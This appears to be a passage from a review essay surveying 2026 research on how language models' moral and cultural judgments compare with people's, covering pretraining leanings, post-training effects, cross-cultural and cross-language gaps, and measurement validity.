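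Shared machinery might also explain why some models let morality affect their judgments of grammar, an error that people don't make. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared how models and people rated sentences for morality and for grammar. The moral ratings of three open models correlated with human ones at 0.91 to 0.98. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about funding clean water at 9.29. Many models also priced objects lower when the sentence described a harm. A model can therefore match people's moral ratings almost perfectly and still have a conception of goodness that isn't quite human.

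### Moral judgments without labels

Base models do poorly when asked moral questions directly, perhaps because they aren't trained to answer questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to draw out what four base models had learned without showing them any correct answers.

Their method begins with a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," and randomly labels a few of them true or false. It then proposes labels for other claims, or changes existing ones, to increase

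$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ on claim $x_i$. A set of labels scores well if the model finds each one predictable from the rest. The method also penalises contradictions, and it sometimes accepts a worse labelling to avoid getting stuck.

On about 2,000 everyday moral claims, the resulting labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. The finished chat versions did worse when asked directly, even with many examples in the prompt. On the ETHICS benchmark, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96% for Mistral. Questions about which of two outcomes is better were harder, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 52% to 60%. A third test covered whether various groups of people have basic human rights. The error rate was 12.0% for the base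 models, 9.9% for the chat versions, and 4.1% for the new method.

The method works only if a distinction is already prominent in the model, so these results are good evidence that pretraining makes the distinction between right and wrong prominent. But the target answers came from crowdworkers, who for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Both collections were public before the models were trained, so the training text may have included some of the answers. A model can also label a claim correctly without acting on it, as with the base model that had learned about poisoning but predicted a fair coin.

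### What post-training removes

The formula for reinforcement learning also shows when a leaning from pretraining should survive. If two answers differ in reward by $\Delta$, training multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded answer by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Suppose one base model gives that answer 10% of the time and another gives it 50% of the time. If $\beta\Delta$ is 1, training raises these rates to 23% and 73%, so the models still differ greatly. If it is 5, the rates become 94% and 99%. Leanings from pretraining should therefore last longest where competing answers earn nearly the same reward, which may be why an unplanned preference for freedom or love is so durable.

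In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. They did this for both sides of six disagreements. Models trained on example answers soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions.

The models also gradually lost the ability to take the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify the answer expressing the opposing view. With Llama 3.1, both abilities fell almost to zero. After the team gave it a little training on recognising the two views, both abilities recovered to over 90%, while its new default mostly remained. The model had probably retained its knowledge of the opposing view, or could at least relearn it easily. However, the recognition questions closely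 resembled the instructions to take a side, which may explain some of the recovery. Commercial post-training is also rarely so one-sided.

Ordinary post-training also makes models somewhat worse at predicting how people respond. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Base models nearly always did better than their finished versions. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

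Binz and colleagues found the largest losses in experiments on language and reasoning. In the reasoning experiments, post-training may replace common human errors with correct answers, which isn't a loss of human values. The evidence on opinions is mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 through its training. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to people's on the World Values Survey but further from them on two other sets of opinion questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that base models already contain some information about how human opinion is distributed, but finished models are generally better at estimating it when asked.

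The direction of change also depends on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested cases where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Instruction tuning made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to allow the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. A finished model's defaults therefore don't reliably show what its base model's defaults were.

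### How closely models' moral judgments match people's

Current models match people well on simple moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items selected from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority on 88.3 to 88.9% of items, and any two people agreed 88.1% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching one other person, so these similar figures don't show that the models are as humanlike as the humans. If any two of three people agree on 88.1% of yes-or-no questions, each person matches the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it.

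People and models also chose reasons from lists that included harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The table shows how much these choices overlapped, with 1 meaning they were always identical.

| Reasons for judgments about | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday actions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses: moral principle | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Excuses: why valid or not | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
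| Fairness | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People disagree so much about reasons that a model differs from a person only slightly more than another person does. More strikingly, the models resemble one another more than people do. But a stated reason may not be what produced the judgment, and only five people took part in the study.

Models agree with people less on harder questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments well where most people agreed, but they failed to reproduce the spread of opinion where people were divided. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframing to the two original options in each dilemma. GPT-5's choices scored 0.38 for agreement with people's on one set of dilemmas and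 0.34 on another. A perfect match would score 1, and random choice would score about 0.25.

### Which people the models resemble

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They used 47 questions about values and opinions and scored each answer by its distance from the person's own, so that

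$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{\text{number of options}}.$$

Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores are not evidence of close agreement. If people's answers were spread evenly over a ten-point scale, random answers would score 0.67 on average, and always choosing a middle option would score 0.75. Real answers aren't spread evenly, so this comparison doesn't prove that any model did worse than chance.

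The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, better educated or living in more Western parts of Europe. Country alone explained about as much of the variation as 15 personal characteristics together. The team asked every question in English, which may have favoured some groups over others.

Wider comparisons also find a Western leaning. When models answer as a "typical person", *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that their answers fall among those of Catholic European countries and vary much less than real people's. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies, and found that the models underestimated how much the societies differ. GPT-5's estimates of how societies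 differ on a given situation had an average correlation of only 0.27 with the real differences.

Models' agreement with human moral judgments also varies by language. Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those speakers was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish and Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The model they examined most closely reasoned mainly about duty in Hindi and mainly about consequences in the other five languages. This pattern would fit a corpus with little Hindi text, but poor comprehension of the Hindi dilemmas could also produce it.

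### Why the marks don't identify the text

Researchers often attribute models' Western leaning to training mostly on English web pages, which would be expected to produce one. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) give reasons for caution about this explanation in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They tried to place 12 models on a well-known map of cultural values, based on ten survey questions and data from 88 countries. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expressive half, where most Western countries are.

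The models' exact positions were much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad found that random sampling and rewording caused more variation than the differences between models did in 42% of the combinations of model and question. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries.

The three Qwen2.5 models show how risky it is to infer a model's pretraining data from such a position. On the axis from traditional to secular values, the largest scored −0.60 and the two smaller ones 3.77 and 3.96. All three are from the same developer and generation and presumably learned from similar text, so size or post-training could explain a gap that looks cultural. Similarly, in the European survey, Mistral's large model scored 0.71 on the questions that every model answered, while its medium model scored 0.58, the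 same as GPT-5.5.

Differences between model families, such as Llama and Gemma, are more consistent, but the families differ in much more than their share of pretraining text about people. Cho and colleagues looked for features that might predict how much models confuse moral and grammatical value. Models with more pretraining tokens confused them less, with a correlation of −0.71, but one generation of Qwen models seemed to account for this. They had no figures for how much of the text was about people. Olmo's corpus is public, but we can't tell from a single family what effect a different share of text about people would have had.

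Even if Meta and Google published their corpora, the share of text about humans might not explain the reward models' preferences. As with the lost-wallet stories, a preference for "freedom" over "love" may depend on the balance between the values people write about, rather than on how much other text the corpus contains. A better test would be to count the passages praising independence and those praising affection in each corpus, then check whether the ratio predicts the models' rankings.
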